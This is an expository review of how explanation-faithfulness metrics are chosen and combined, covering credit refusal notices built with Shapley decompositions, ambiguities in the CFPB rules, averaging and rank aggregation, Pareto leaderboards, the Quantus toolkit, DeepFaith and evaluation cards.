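| Test | Comparisons | Favourable response | Combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infidelity | The input after random changes | The score falls by the predicted amount | Average |
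| Comprehensiveness | The input without the named features | The score falls a lot | None needed, since there is one comparison |
| Faithfulness correlation | The input with random groups of features replaced | The score falls more for groups that the explanation rates as more important | Correlation |

Even within one test, which method scores best can depend on how the test is set up. Yeh and colleagues show that many existing explanation methods are each the best possible for infidelity under some choice of random changes to the input, so infidelity can't identify the best method until someone has decided which changes matter.

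### A bank's procedure for selecting reasons

*Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition* (Nair, Feng and colleagues, 2022) proposed a procedure for writing refusal notices. The team worked at the US bank Wells Fargo, which later applied for a patent on the procedure. The procedure uses the log-odds of default, ln(p / (1 − p)), where p is the predicted probability that the applicant will default.

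1. Choose a reference profile that the model would approve.
2. Starting from the reference, switch one feature at a time to the applicant's value and record how much the log-odds change at each switch.
3. Repeat this for every possible order of switching, and average the changes for each feature. This average is the feature's Baseline Shapley, or B-Shap, contribution. The contributions add up to the whole gap between applicant and reference.
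4. Name the features with the largest contributions.

Nair and colleagues tried this on simulated credit-card data, refusing anyone with a default probability above 25%. They compared applicants with a favourable reference profile, which had a probability of 1.6%. One refused applicant had a probability of 29.4%. The length of the credit history accounted for 59% of the gap between that applicant and the reference, and recent credit inquiries accounted for 36%.

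How features are grouped also matters. For a second applicant, at 85.8%, the two largest contributions among ten separate features both concerned overdue payments, so a notice with two reasons would give almost the same reason twice. When Nair and colleagues merged closely related features, overdue payments came first and the length of the credit history second.

Shanklin and colleagues work out what test of faithfulness this procedure implies. If every notice has the same number of reasons, naming the largest contributions means choosing the notice with the highest mean contribution. They prove that this ranks notices in the same order as a version of faithfulness correlation:

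- **Comparisons:** replace groups of the applicant's factors with the reference values, giving the most weight to groups that contain one factor or all but one.
- **Favourable response:** the log-odds of default fall more when the group includes more of the factors named in the notice.
- **Combination:** correlation.

The bank's notices necessarily get the highest score on this test, which is another case of Zhou and Shah's point that every explainer defines a metric on which it scores highest. The score therefore can't justify the procedure, and Shanklin and colleagues look for a justification elsewhere, in the notice's form, the rules on its content and the purposes of the law.

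### What the legal setting supports

They conclude that these considerations support an approved reference close to the cutoff. A notice explains why the lender refused an application instead of approving it, and it is meant to teach the applicant where they fell short. One of the CFPB's two examples of acceptable methods compares the applicant with people who scored at or slightly above the passing mark.

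In Nair's figures, the first applicant's log-odds were −0.88, the cutoff was −1.10 and the reference was −4.12. The applicant was 3.24 from the reference but only 0.22, or 7% of that distance, from the cutoff. The notice therefore mostly explains why the applicant isn't an excellent customer, when they need to know what would have got them approved.

However, the legal support for a near-cutoff reference is weaker than the argument suggests. The CFPB's other example compares the applicant with all applicants. Both examples also assume that each factor has its own score, as in a traditional points system, but no such score exists in a model where the effect of one factor depends on others.

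Comparing refused applicants with people who just passed also leaves a lot undecided, including which of those people to use. *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (Sudjianto and Burakov, 2026) compared simulated refused applicants with a random set of people who had just passed, and then with those the model treated as most similar to the applicant. The leading reason for refusal differed between the two comparisons for 32% of applicants. Replacing the trained model with the true formula behind the simulated defaults changed the leading reason for only about 7%.

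The table shows an applicant picked as an extreme case. This person had one seriously overdue account and was using 53% of their credit limit.

| | Random near-passers | Similar near-passers |
|---|---|---|
| Average share of credit limit in use | 53% | 27% |
| Share with an overdue account | 54% | 100% |
| Contribution of overdue payments | 1.87 | 0.61 |
| Contribution of card debt and limits | −0.07 | 1.14 |

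Card debt would be absent from the notice with the first set but would be the main reason with the second. Both sets fit the CFPB's description of people at or slightly above the passing mark, and the mathematics of B-Shap gives no reason to prefer either.

### Two questions the law leaves open

The legal setting gives even less guidance on factors that act together. Shanklin and colleagues imagine a model in which a short credit history and high credit use raise the log-odds by 4, but only when both are present. Overdue payments independently raise them by 3, and credit inquiries by 2.5.

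| Factor | B-Shap contribution | Fall in log-odds if only this factor changes |
|---|---|---|
| Short credit history | 2 | 4 |
| High credit use | 2 | 4 |
| Overdue payments | 3 | 3 |
| Credit inquiries | 2.5 | 2.5 |

A notice with two reasons would name overdue payments and inquiries, because B-Shap splits the joint effect between the other two factors. But correcting either omitted factor would help the applicant more than correcting either named one. If the high credit use were a clerical error, the notice would give the applicant no reason to check it.

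Ranking factors by the effect of changing each one separately can fail too. Suppose the model instead adds a penalty of 4 if either the history is short or the credit use is high, and the applicant has both problems. Fixing one leaves the penalty in place, so each factor gets 0 and the notice might mention neither. B-Shap would give each factor 2. The aim of avoiding double counting favours B-Shap, but the aim of helping applicants find consequential errors can count against it, and the law doesn't rank these aims.

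The educational purpose can also conflict with the duty to state the actual reasons. *Feature Responsiveness Scores* (Cheon, Friedler and Ustun, 2024) tested explanations on data about home-equity loans. With a simple logistic model, 41% of refused applicants could have won approval by changing a single feature. Another 37% would have had to change several, and 22% could not have won approval by any change the researchers considered possible. When SHAP was used to select four features for each notice, 77% of notices included no feature that the applicant could have changed on its own to win approval. For the 59% of applicants who had no such feature, no other method of selection could have found one.

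Cheon and colleagues propose naming only features that could win approval if changed on their own, ranked by how many of the possible changes would do so. When no change could reverse a refusal, they suggest withholding the explanation and alerting developers or regulators. US lenders can't rely on this approach alone, because they must disclose the principal reasons for a refusal even when the applicant can do nothing about them. Usefulness to the applicant therefore can't be the only standard, though the disclosure requirement doesn't settle how much it should count when choosing among several faithful notices.

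Short notices can also be faithful and still mislead. Cheon and colleagues found an applicant with a monthly income of 4,100 whom the model would approve only if that income fell by at least 581. A notice that listed "income" as the reason would meet the CFPB's standard for detail, but the applicant would almost certainly try to earn more.

### One requirement or several

Shanklin and colleagues conclude from such cases that faithfulness is one requirement, that an explanation's claim about the model must be true. They argue that this requirement is incomplete because a list of features doesn't make clear which claim is meant. In the three-feature example, naming a could mean that a was enough for the refusal, which is true, or that the refusal depended on a, which is false. Once someone decides which meaning the notice has, sufficiency and comprehensiveness no longer contradict each other.

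A rival view is that the metrics measure different things under the same name. Tomsett and others, whom Shanklin and colleagues cite, applied reliability tests from psychology to heat-map metrics in 2020 and found that the metrics didn't measure the same notion of fidelity. Shanklin and colleagues reply that all eight of their metrics evaluate an explanation using the same evidence, namely the model's scores on the original and altered inputs.

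That reply is partly circular, because their framework accepts only tests that use this evidence. It excludes ROAR, which retrains the model, and any test that traces the model's internal computation. Like AXE, the tests in the framework can't distinguish two models that always give the same output but compute it differently, while a test of internal computation might. People who disagree about which kind of test matters are disagreeing about what faithfulness is. Shanklin and colleagues limit their conclusion to the kinds of metric they studied. For those metrics, both views imply much the same thing in practice, that a lender has to decide what its notice claims before it can choose a test.

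Shanklin and colleagues' framework can't rule out the other rival view, that some metrics are wrong. They reply that the framework reproduces each metric's ranking exactly, so the metrics define different quantities and aren't just noisy measurements of the same one. But a precisely defined quantity can still be useless. Their formal conditions would also allow comprehensiveness with its sign reversed, a test that gives the best score to explanations naming the least relevant features.

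Tests may also disagree because of ordinary error. B-Shap scores mixtures of the applicant and the reference, and some mixtures may be unlike any real applicant. Nair and colleagues warn that the model is unreliable for such cases, which is one reason they group related features. If two tests disagree because one uses more unrealistic mixtures, the purpose of the notice won't explain the difference. Shanklin and colleagues accept that disagreement can have several sources at once. Their thesis is convincing for sufficiency and comprehensiveness, which measure clearly different things, but less so when two tests differ only in what replaces a missing feature.

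### Whether a lender could choose the test that suits it

In *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022) argue that lenders have a motive and the means to choose convenient explanations. An applicant may use the stated reasons to challenge a refusal, so the lender benefits from reasons that are hard to contest. The lender can choose the explanation method, its settings, the reference data and even the model. In one of their experiments on medical data, two models agreed on 94% of predictions, but SHAP's explanations of the same prediction could differ considerably between the models.

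The reference data may be the easiest of these to exploit. If the applicant and the reference have the same value for a feature, switching it doesn't change the model's output, so its B-Shap contribution is zero. A lender whose model penalises certain postcodes could compare each refused applicant only with approved applicants from the same postcode. Postcode would then never appear in a notice, however heavily the model relied on it. Bordt and colleagues give a similar example with two groups, in which changing the reference data moves almost all the importance from one feature to another.

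Such a lender would probably break the rule against leaving out a principal reason, but applicants couldn't tell this from their notices. The CFPB also accepts only its two example methods and others with "substantially similar" results, and a same-postcode comparison seems hard to defend on that basis. However, the interpretation doesn't specify how similar the results must be, and the two example methods can produce different results.

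Suppose a refused applicant scores 20 points for payment history and 25 for length of credit history. Applicants who barely passed average 30 and 40, so compared with them the shortfalls are 10 and 15, and length of history is the leading reason. All applicants together average 45 and 42, so compared with that group the shortfalls are 25 and 17, and payment history leads. A lender could lawfully use either method. The choice matters less when the notice gives four reasons, because both factors will often appear, but it can still determine which factor fills the fourth place.

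None of this shows that lenders choose methods to suit themselves. Bordt and colleagues show that lenders have the opportunity to do so, but they don't examine real notices. Honest lenders also have to pick a reference.

Shanklin and colleagues want anyone who uses a test to state and justify the three choices behind it. This would make a same-postcode reference visible and awkward to defend. It would constrain the treatment of joint effects less, because a lender could cite double counting to justify using B-Shap or the educational purpose to justify rejecting it. The CFPB's interpretation also doesn't require lenders to publish such a justification.

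As a different safeguard, Wickstrøm and colleagues suggest that researchers who compare explanation methods rank them across many settings instead of one. A lender could similarly average each factor's contribution across several acceptable references. For Sudjianto and Burakov's extreme applicant, the average contribution would be 1.24 for overdue payments and 0.54 for card debt, so both would appear in the notice. The lender would have less room to choose a convenient result, provided that someone else decided which references to include.

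## Scoring explanations on several dimensions at once

A lender has to choose one test of faithfulness and defend it. Someone who also wants explanations to be stable, short and easy to use ends up with several scores, and a different explanation may do best on each. The simplest way to combine the scores is to average them.

### Averages and their weights

Suppose three explanation methods have these scores, where higher is better:

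| Method | Faithfulness | Stability | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| B | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| C | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.6 |

They tie only because both scores have the same weight. If faithfulness has a weight of w and stability a weight of 1 − w, the averages are:

A = 0.3 + 0.6w

B = 0.6

C = 0.9 − 0.6w

A scores highest, at 0.606, when w is 0.51, but C scores highest when w is 0.49. B never ranks first outright, whatever the weights, although someone who can't accept a score of 0.3 on any dimension would pick it. Equal weights also reflect a judgment about how much stability is worth, so they aren't neutral.

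Differences in scale can also give metrics unequal weight, which is one reason Schuff and colleagues advise against averaging. If faithfulness scores run from 0.1 to 0.9 and stability scores only from 0.60 to 0.65, a plain average will nearly always rank methods by faithfulness. Evaluators can rescale each metric so that the worst method gets 0 and the best gets 1. But then a gap of 0.05 in stability, which may be noise, counts as much as a gap of 0.8 in faithfulness, and every score depends on which methods are compared.

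More elaborate formulas have the same difficulty. Chatterjee, Colombo and Raimundo (2025), in *Multi-criteria Rank-based Aggregation for Explainable AI*, borrow one called TOPSIS from decision analysis. It compares each option with an imaginary best option, which has the top score on every metric, and an imaginary worst one:

closeness = distance from worst / (distance from best + distance from worst)

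In the example above, the best option is (0.9, 0.9) and the worst is (0.3, 0.3). A's closeness equals the weight of faithfulness, C's equals the weight of stability, and B's is 0.5. The three therefore tie at equal weights, and any unequal weighting puts A or C first, as before.

Chatterjee and colleagues use these closeness values to blend explanations instead of choosing one. LIME, SHAP and a rule-based method called Anchor each rank the features, and methods that score better on faithfulness, stability and complexity get more weight. The researchers then score the blend on the same three metrics. Their main goal is for it not to be the worst on any of them. This is a low bar, because a blend of three explanations will usually score somewhere between them. If one of the three is wrong about the model, the blend is partly wrong too.

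### Ranks that depend on the competition

Averaging ranks gets rid of the scales. But a method's rank depends on who else is competing, so adding methods can reverse the order of two that were already there. In this example, A beats B on two metrics out of three. Then C and D join, and on the third metric both land between B and A:

| | Metric 1 | Metric 2 | Metric 3 | Mean rank (lower is better) |
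|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, against B only | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1.33 |
| B, against A only | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1.67 |
| A, with C and D | 1 | 1 | 4 | 2.00 |
| B, with C and D | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1.67 |

B now wins overall, though neither A nor B has changed.

Benavoli, Corani and Mangili (2015), in *Should we really use post-hoc tests based on mean-ranks?*, found the same problem in a statistical test that researchers use to compare classifiers across datasets. In one constructed example, two classifiers each win on ten of twenty datasets by the same margin, so comparing them alone shows no difference. Adding three other classifiers to the comparison makes the difference between the original two statistically significant. This happens because all three rank between the original two whenever the second wins, but none do when the first wins.

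This also happens with real data. Benavoli and colleagues compared two versions of a simple classifier, naive Bayes, on 54 datasets, each time including two other classifiers in the comparison. The difference between the two versions was significant with seven of the ten possible pairs of other classifiers. They also describe how a researcher could benefit, perhaps unintentionally, by including weaker variants of a new method. When the new method beats its rival, the variants rank between the two and widen the gap, but when the rival wins, they rank below both and the gap stays small.

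They recommend tests that use only the two methods being compared, such as the Wilcoxon signed-rank test. Saifullah and colleagues did this in their study of scanned documents, and many apparent differences disappeared. On sparseness, a measure of how few features an explanation relies on, most of the 13 methods were statistically indistinguishable even though their mean ranks were far apart. But pairwise tests don't always produce an overall winner. If three metrics order the methods ABC, BCA and CAB, then A beats B on two of them, B beats C on two, and C beats A on two.

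### A leaderboard with several winners

Schuff's group proposes keeping the scores separate. A system is on the Pareto front if no other system is at least as good on every score and better on at least one. With the faithfulness and stability scores above, A, B and C are all on the front. A fourth method with 0.5 on both isn't, because B scores higher on both. To get a ranking, one removes the first front, finds the front among the remaining systems, and repeats. This needs no weights or common scale, because it uses only the order of the systems on each score.

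Schuff and colleagues built two such leaderboards for the 15 question-answering systems in their HotpotQA study. One used six human measures: usability, mental effort, utility, correctness, consistency and completion time. The other used automatic scores.

| Front | By human measures | By automatic scores |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | FE2H on ALBERT, Longformer, S2G-large, HGN, Text-CAN, IRC; gold answers with gold sentences; random answers with gold sentences | Gold answers with gold sentences |
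| 2 | AMGN, SAE, GRN, DecompRC; gold answers with all sentences; random answers with random sentences | FE2H on ALBERT, AMGN; gold answers with all sentences; random answers with gold sentences |
| 3 | Gold answers with random sentences | Longformer, HGN, IRC; gold answers with random sentences |
| 4 | – | S2G-large, Text-CAN |
| 5 | – | SAE, GRN |
| 6 | – | DecompRC |
| 7 | – | Random answers with random sentences |

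On the human measures, eight systems share the first Pareto front, including one that gives random answers and scored 20.8 out of 100 for usability. HGN, also on that front, beat it on usability, utility and consistency, so the random-answer system must owe its place to another measure, most likely effort or time. People can probably reject a wrong answer quickly when the right evidence is next to it. The second front also ranks very different systems equally, with SAE (usability 86.7) alongside a system that gives random answers and random sentences (23.3).

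A place on the first front is also easy to overrate. Each system on the second front is dominated by at least one system on the first, but not necessarily by all of them. IRC, for example, doesn't dominate SAE, which had a higher usability score (86.7 against 83.3), although Schuff and colleagues write that IRC's combination of strengths dominates the systems on lower fronts.

One of two limits that Schuff and colleagues acknowledge is that fronts fill up as the number of scores grows, because each new score gives every system another chance to be unbeaten. If 15 systems had random, unrelated scores, about three of them would be on the first front with two scores, about six with three scores, and about 13 with six. Eight out of 15 is better than 13, so the human measures do contain information, but the leaderboard preserves little of it. Schuff and colleagues advise adding scores only when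 there are enough additional systems.

The automatic scores produced seven fronts, but this may be less informative than it looks, because many of the scores are variants of one another, such as the precision, recall and F1 of the same answers, and variants rarely produce conflicting rankings. A leaderboard can therefore look more decisive simply because its scores are redundant.

The other limit is that a developer can reach the first front by excelling on one metric. A method with 0.95 for faithfulness and 0 for stability would join A, B and C there. Schuff and colleagues reply that a remarkable system would create a new front of its own, as a method with 0.95 on both would. That is true, but until such a system appears, the lopsided method ranks equally with the others. A minimum score on each dimension would help, and a minimum for correctness would have excluded the random answers. But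 someone has to choose the minimum, which again requires a judgement about priorities.

They still expect a diverse set of scores to discourage over-optimisation, because raising one score would probably lower others. Their evidence is research in which managers made better decisions when their pay depended on several measures of a strategic goal instead of one. They call it a hypothesis that the same holds for AI developers.

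### Toolkits that compute dozens of metrics

Evaluators who want many scores no longer have to program them. Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Quantus*, introduced a free Python package of that name with more than 30 metrics. *XAI-Units* (2025), the paper for a rival toolkit, cites a survey that names Quantus as one of the most popular options. The Quantus paper's comparison with other software lists 27 of its metrics, while none of the three other libraries had more than two:

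| What the metrics test | Number in Quantus |
|---|---|
| Faithfulness | 9 |
| Localisation | 6 |
| Stability under small changes | 4 |
| Complexity | 3 |
| Formal rules, such as scores adding up to the output | 3 |
| Whether the explanation changes when the model or its labels are scrambled | 2 |

Averaging all 27 metrics would give faithfulness a weight of 33% and the scrambling tests 7%. Those weights would reflect only how many metrics of each kind researchers have invented and the package includes.

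Hedström and colleagues don't recommend such an average. They write that no metric suits every task and that results can be highly sensitive to a metric's settings, so the package warns users about this and includes tutorials for checking how a setting, such as the fill-in value, affects the ranking. But a user can also compute a score with a single line of code, which makes it as easy to try every metric and report only the best score as to report them all, and the software can't control which users do.

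More metrics also don't show why a score is low. The method may have explained the model badly, or the model may have behaved oddly on the test inputs. *XAI-Units* calls this the blame problem and tries to avoid it by testing methods in a more controlled setting. Seth and Sankarapu (2025) argue in *Bridging the Gap in XAI* that Quantus also has trouble aligning explanations with human judgement. Adding automatic metrics won't fix that unless someone checks them against people's judgements.

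### An explainer trained on ten metrics

If developers can compute ten metrics, they can also train on ten metrics. Guo, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *DeepFaith*, do this with a network that learns to explain another model:

1. For each input, they generate explanations with up to 14 existing methods.
2. They remove near-duplicates.
3. They score the remaining explanations on ten faithfulness metrics and discard any that falls near the bottom on even one of them.
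4. They train the network to imitate the survivors.
5. They gradually switch to a second goal. When random groups of features are removed, the total importance the network gave each group should correlate with the change in the model's output.

They tested the network on 12 combinations of dataset and model, covering images, text and tables. It had the best mean rank over the ten metrics on all 12, though it tied for first on two. It is also fast, taking about 3 milliseconds per image on one task where Kernel SHAP took 69.

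Guo and colleagues support the approach with a theorem. If one explanation achieves the best possible correlation for every choice of groups, it is also optimal on all ten metrics. The theorem assumes that such an explanation exists, and for many models it doesn't. The film review with two redundant words, "superb" and "loved", shows why. Suppose that deleting words lowers the classifier's confidence by these amounts:

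| Deleted words | Fall in confidence |
|---|---|
| "superb" | 0.02 |
| "acting" | 0.05 |
| "superb" and "loved" | 0.30 |
| "acting" and "loved" | 0.07 |

The first two rows require "acting" to have a higher importance score than "superb". The last two require "superb" plus "loved" to exceed "acting" plus "loved", so "superb" must have the higher score. No set of scores can satisfy both requirements. The theorem therefore doesn't apply to a classifier like this one, and a developer who trains on all ten metrics makes trade-offs between them. This fits the result in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* that faithfulness tests can rank the same explanations in opposite orders.

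The results also contain a real case of the reversal that Benavoli and colleagues warned about. On retinal scans with a model called DeiT, Guo and colleagues compared 15 methods. Kernel SHAP beat DeepFaith on six of the ten metrics but had the worse mean rank, 4.2 against 3.4:

| Metric | DeepFaith score (rank) | Kernel SHAP score (rank) |
|---|---|---|
| Region perturbation (higher is better) | 0.643 (2) | 0.683 (1) |
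| Deletion (lower is better) | 0.356 (2) | 0.314 (1) |
| IROF (higher is better) | 0.638 (2) | 0.678 (1) |
| Positive perturbation (lower is better) | 0.368 (4) | 0.300 (1) |
| Monotonicity correlation (higher is better) | 0.897 (3) | 0.928 (2) |
| Faithfulness estimate (higher is better) | 0.475 (10) | 0.649 (5) |
| Insertion (higher is better) | 0.944 (1) | 0.888 (6) |
| Negative perturbation (higher is better) | 0.917 (2) | 0.853 (7) |
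| Infidelity, rewritten as a correlation (higher is better) | 0.089 (3) | 0.038 (8) |
| Faithfulness correlation (higher is better) | 0.217 (5) | 0.018 (10) |

Whenever Kernel SHAP ranks below the other method, four methods rank between them, but when it ranks above, there are usually none in between. Without the other 13 methods, Kernel SHAP would have the better mean rank, 1.4 against 1.6.

Kernel SHAP's count of six wins is also inflated, so it doesn't make Kernel SHAP the better method. Three of the ten metrics (deletion, region perturbation and IROF) are practically the same measurement. Deletion averages the confidence that remains as the most important features are removed, and region perturbation averages the confidence lost. For all 15 methods on this task, these two scores add up to between 0.994 and 0.999, and IROF never differs from region perturbation by more than 0.006. If the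 three metrics are counted as one, the two methods tie with four wins each.

The comparison may put Kernel SHAP and LIME at a disadvantage in another way. Both methods estimate importance by sampling altered inputs, and for images Guo and colleagues used ten samples for each method, while Saifullah and colleagues used 200.

Does training on many metrics avoid Goodhart's law or only move the problem? Suppose each metric equals the real quality plus an error, as in El-Mhamdi and Hoang's model. If all the errors have the same variance σ² and any two of them have a correlation of ρ, then averaging n metrics gives

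variance of the average error = σ² × (ρ + (1 − ρ) / n)

Averaging ten metrics with unrelated errors reduces the error variance to 10% of a single metric's. If the errors have a correlation of 0.8, the variance falls only to 82%, so ten metrics are little better than one. DeepFaith's ten metrics all alter the input and record how the same model responds, so they probably share much of their error. Training on all ten should discourage tricks that raise one score and lower another, but the optimiser can still use tricks that raise every score.

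DeepFaith's one real safeguard is that it changes only the explanations, not the model. Zhou and Shah's search for the best-scoring highlights had the same restriction and did no detectable harm. DeepFaith's explanations may well be good, but it used the same ten metrics to select its training examples and to evaluate its results. The main experiments include no metric kept out of training and no test with people. Testing the method on a model with planted features would be more informative.

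### A card for declaring a metric's weaknesses

Gipiškis and Kurasova take a different approach and ask researchers to describe their metrics better. The inspiration for their XAI Evaluation Card is the model card, a widely used form that documents what an AI model does and for whom. It has four parts:

- the metric's name, the property it targets, and whether it relies on a formula, on lay people or on experts at work;
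- the models and data it suits, and its assumptions;
- the available code, the evidence that the metric works, how someone could game it, and where it is known to fail;
- its relation to other metrics, what to do when they disagree, and its limitations.

The gaming entry, the most unusual on the card, describes how a method could score well without improving the property the metric is supposed to measure. In their example card for the deletion test, Gipiškis and Kurasova warn that a method could deliberately select features whose removal makes the input look unnatural, so that the model's confidence falls whether or not those features mattered. A reviewer could act on this warning by asking for a second fill-in value.

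The entry on disagreement is less convincing. When deletion and insertion conflict and the aim is to find features the model depends on, as in a safety audit, the card recommends deletion. But it lists correlated features as a case where deletion fails, because the model can still use a correlated feature that remains. An auditor who suspects that a model uses race, with postcode as a stand-in, faces this problem. The card also advises against using deletion without insertion or some correction for unfamiliar inputs. Picard's experiments suggest that insertion is a poor safeguard, since most of its score came from unfamiliar images.

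The example card gets the direction of the score wrong twice. Lower is better on the deletion test, but the card describes gaming as a way to get a high score and says that redundant features can make the score "artificially low despite a good explanation". The template has no entry for which direction is better, but one would be easy to add.

A metric can be bad even if its card is complete and honest. Deletion, for example, still has all the flaws that Gipiškis and Kurasova disclose. They present the card as a minimum standard that doesn't require any particular validation. It is also meant for papers that introduce a metric, so someone who reuses deletion wouldn't have to fill one in. The entry on disagreement covers only the conflicts with other metrics that authors report, so it leaves out any they computed but dropped.

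To get the card adopted, Gipiškis and Kurasova suggest starting with workshops, adding it to the reproducibility checklists that major conferences already use, and letting language models draft the factual entries. Model cards show that such a form can become widely used, but the paper, from May 2026, gives no example of another group using theirs.

### What an assessment has to avoid

The failures of these proposals, together with the earlier cases, suggest what to look for in any assessment that uses several metrics:

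- Metrics that share a flaw. One wrapper raised comprehensiveness and sufficiency together because both scores depend on masked text. At least one metric should get its evidence in another way, for example from planted features.
- Redundant metrics that count separately. Besides the three near-copies among DeepFaith's ten metrics, Saifullah and colleagues found that two other tests ranked methods almost identically whether they removed 20%, 40% or 60% of the features. Those six scores amount to roughly two.
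- Hidden weights. These can come from scales, from the choice of rivals or from the number of metrics of each kind, as in Quantus. An evaluator can expose them by showing which weights would change the winner.
- Metrics or settings chosen after the results are in. In a comparison by Wickstrøm and colleagues, changing one setting moved a method from last place to first. They also note that localisation metrics have at most one setting to choose, while faithfulness metrics have at least three, so the risk isn't the same everywhere.
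- Differences smaller than the noise. In the SAEBench audit, the smallest reliable gap on TPP was almost as large as the score itself.
- No check from outside. When Pres and colleagues trained a model's behaviour, the rewarded scores rose but an outside measure fell. The check should include people if people will use the explanations, and it should measure their decisions as well as their opinions, because the two can diverge, as they did for Buçinca's participants.

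Some of these requirements conflict. Metrics that provide independent evidence disagree more often than near-copies do, so a better set of metrics usually gives less consistent results. A new task also has too few systems at first to validate a metric against human evaluation. Schuff and colleagues therefore accept a grace period in which evaluators can only assume that their scores are reasonable.

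### The case for a single score

All this takes effort, and there are good arguments for using one number instead. The best is that it makes results comparable. Seth and Sankarapu argue that results are hard to compare when every study uses different metrics, and that the lack of a standard leaves room for manipulation. They add that regulators need something definite to check, since Article 13 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to be transparent. They want a core set of metrics adapted to each field, but their point about manipulation best supports a single compulsory score with fixed settings, because an author who has to report one particular number can't choose the most favorable of 30.

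The time and expense of evaluation also matter. In Saifullah's experiments, a metric that removes features in order of importance took about 3 seconds per explanation on a powerful graphics processor. At that rate, scoring 13 methods on 1,000 documents takes about 11 hours for one metric and one model. Studies with people cost more and take longer to prepare.

A single score also makes progress visible. Among the systems Schuff and colleagues studied, joint-F1 rose from 0.45 in February 2019 to 0.77 in January 2022, and the highest-scoring system was also the one people found most usable. A Pareto front of eight systems shows no such trend, and it doesn't help a buyer who can install only one.

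These arguments are strongest when someone has to make a decision for a known purpose. A bank that has agreed on its priorities can set the weights before it sees any results and then choose the method with the highest total. The arguments are weaker for a whole field, where people have different priorities and a fixed public score soon becomes a target. Both can print the separate scores next to the total, which takes almost no extra work once someone has computed them. One more sentence is often enough to report the trade-off. For the three methods in the first table, it could state that A is best if faithfulness gets more than half the weight, and C is best if it gets less.
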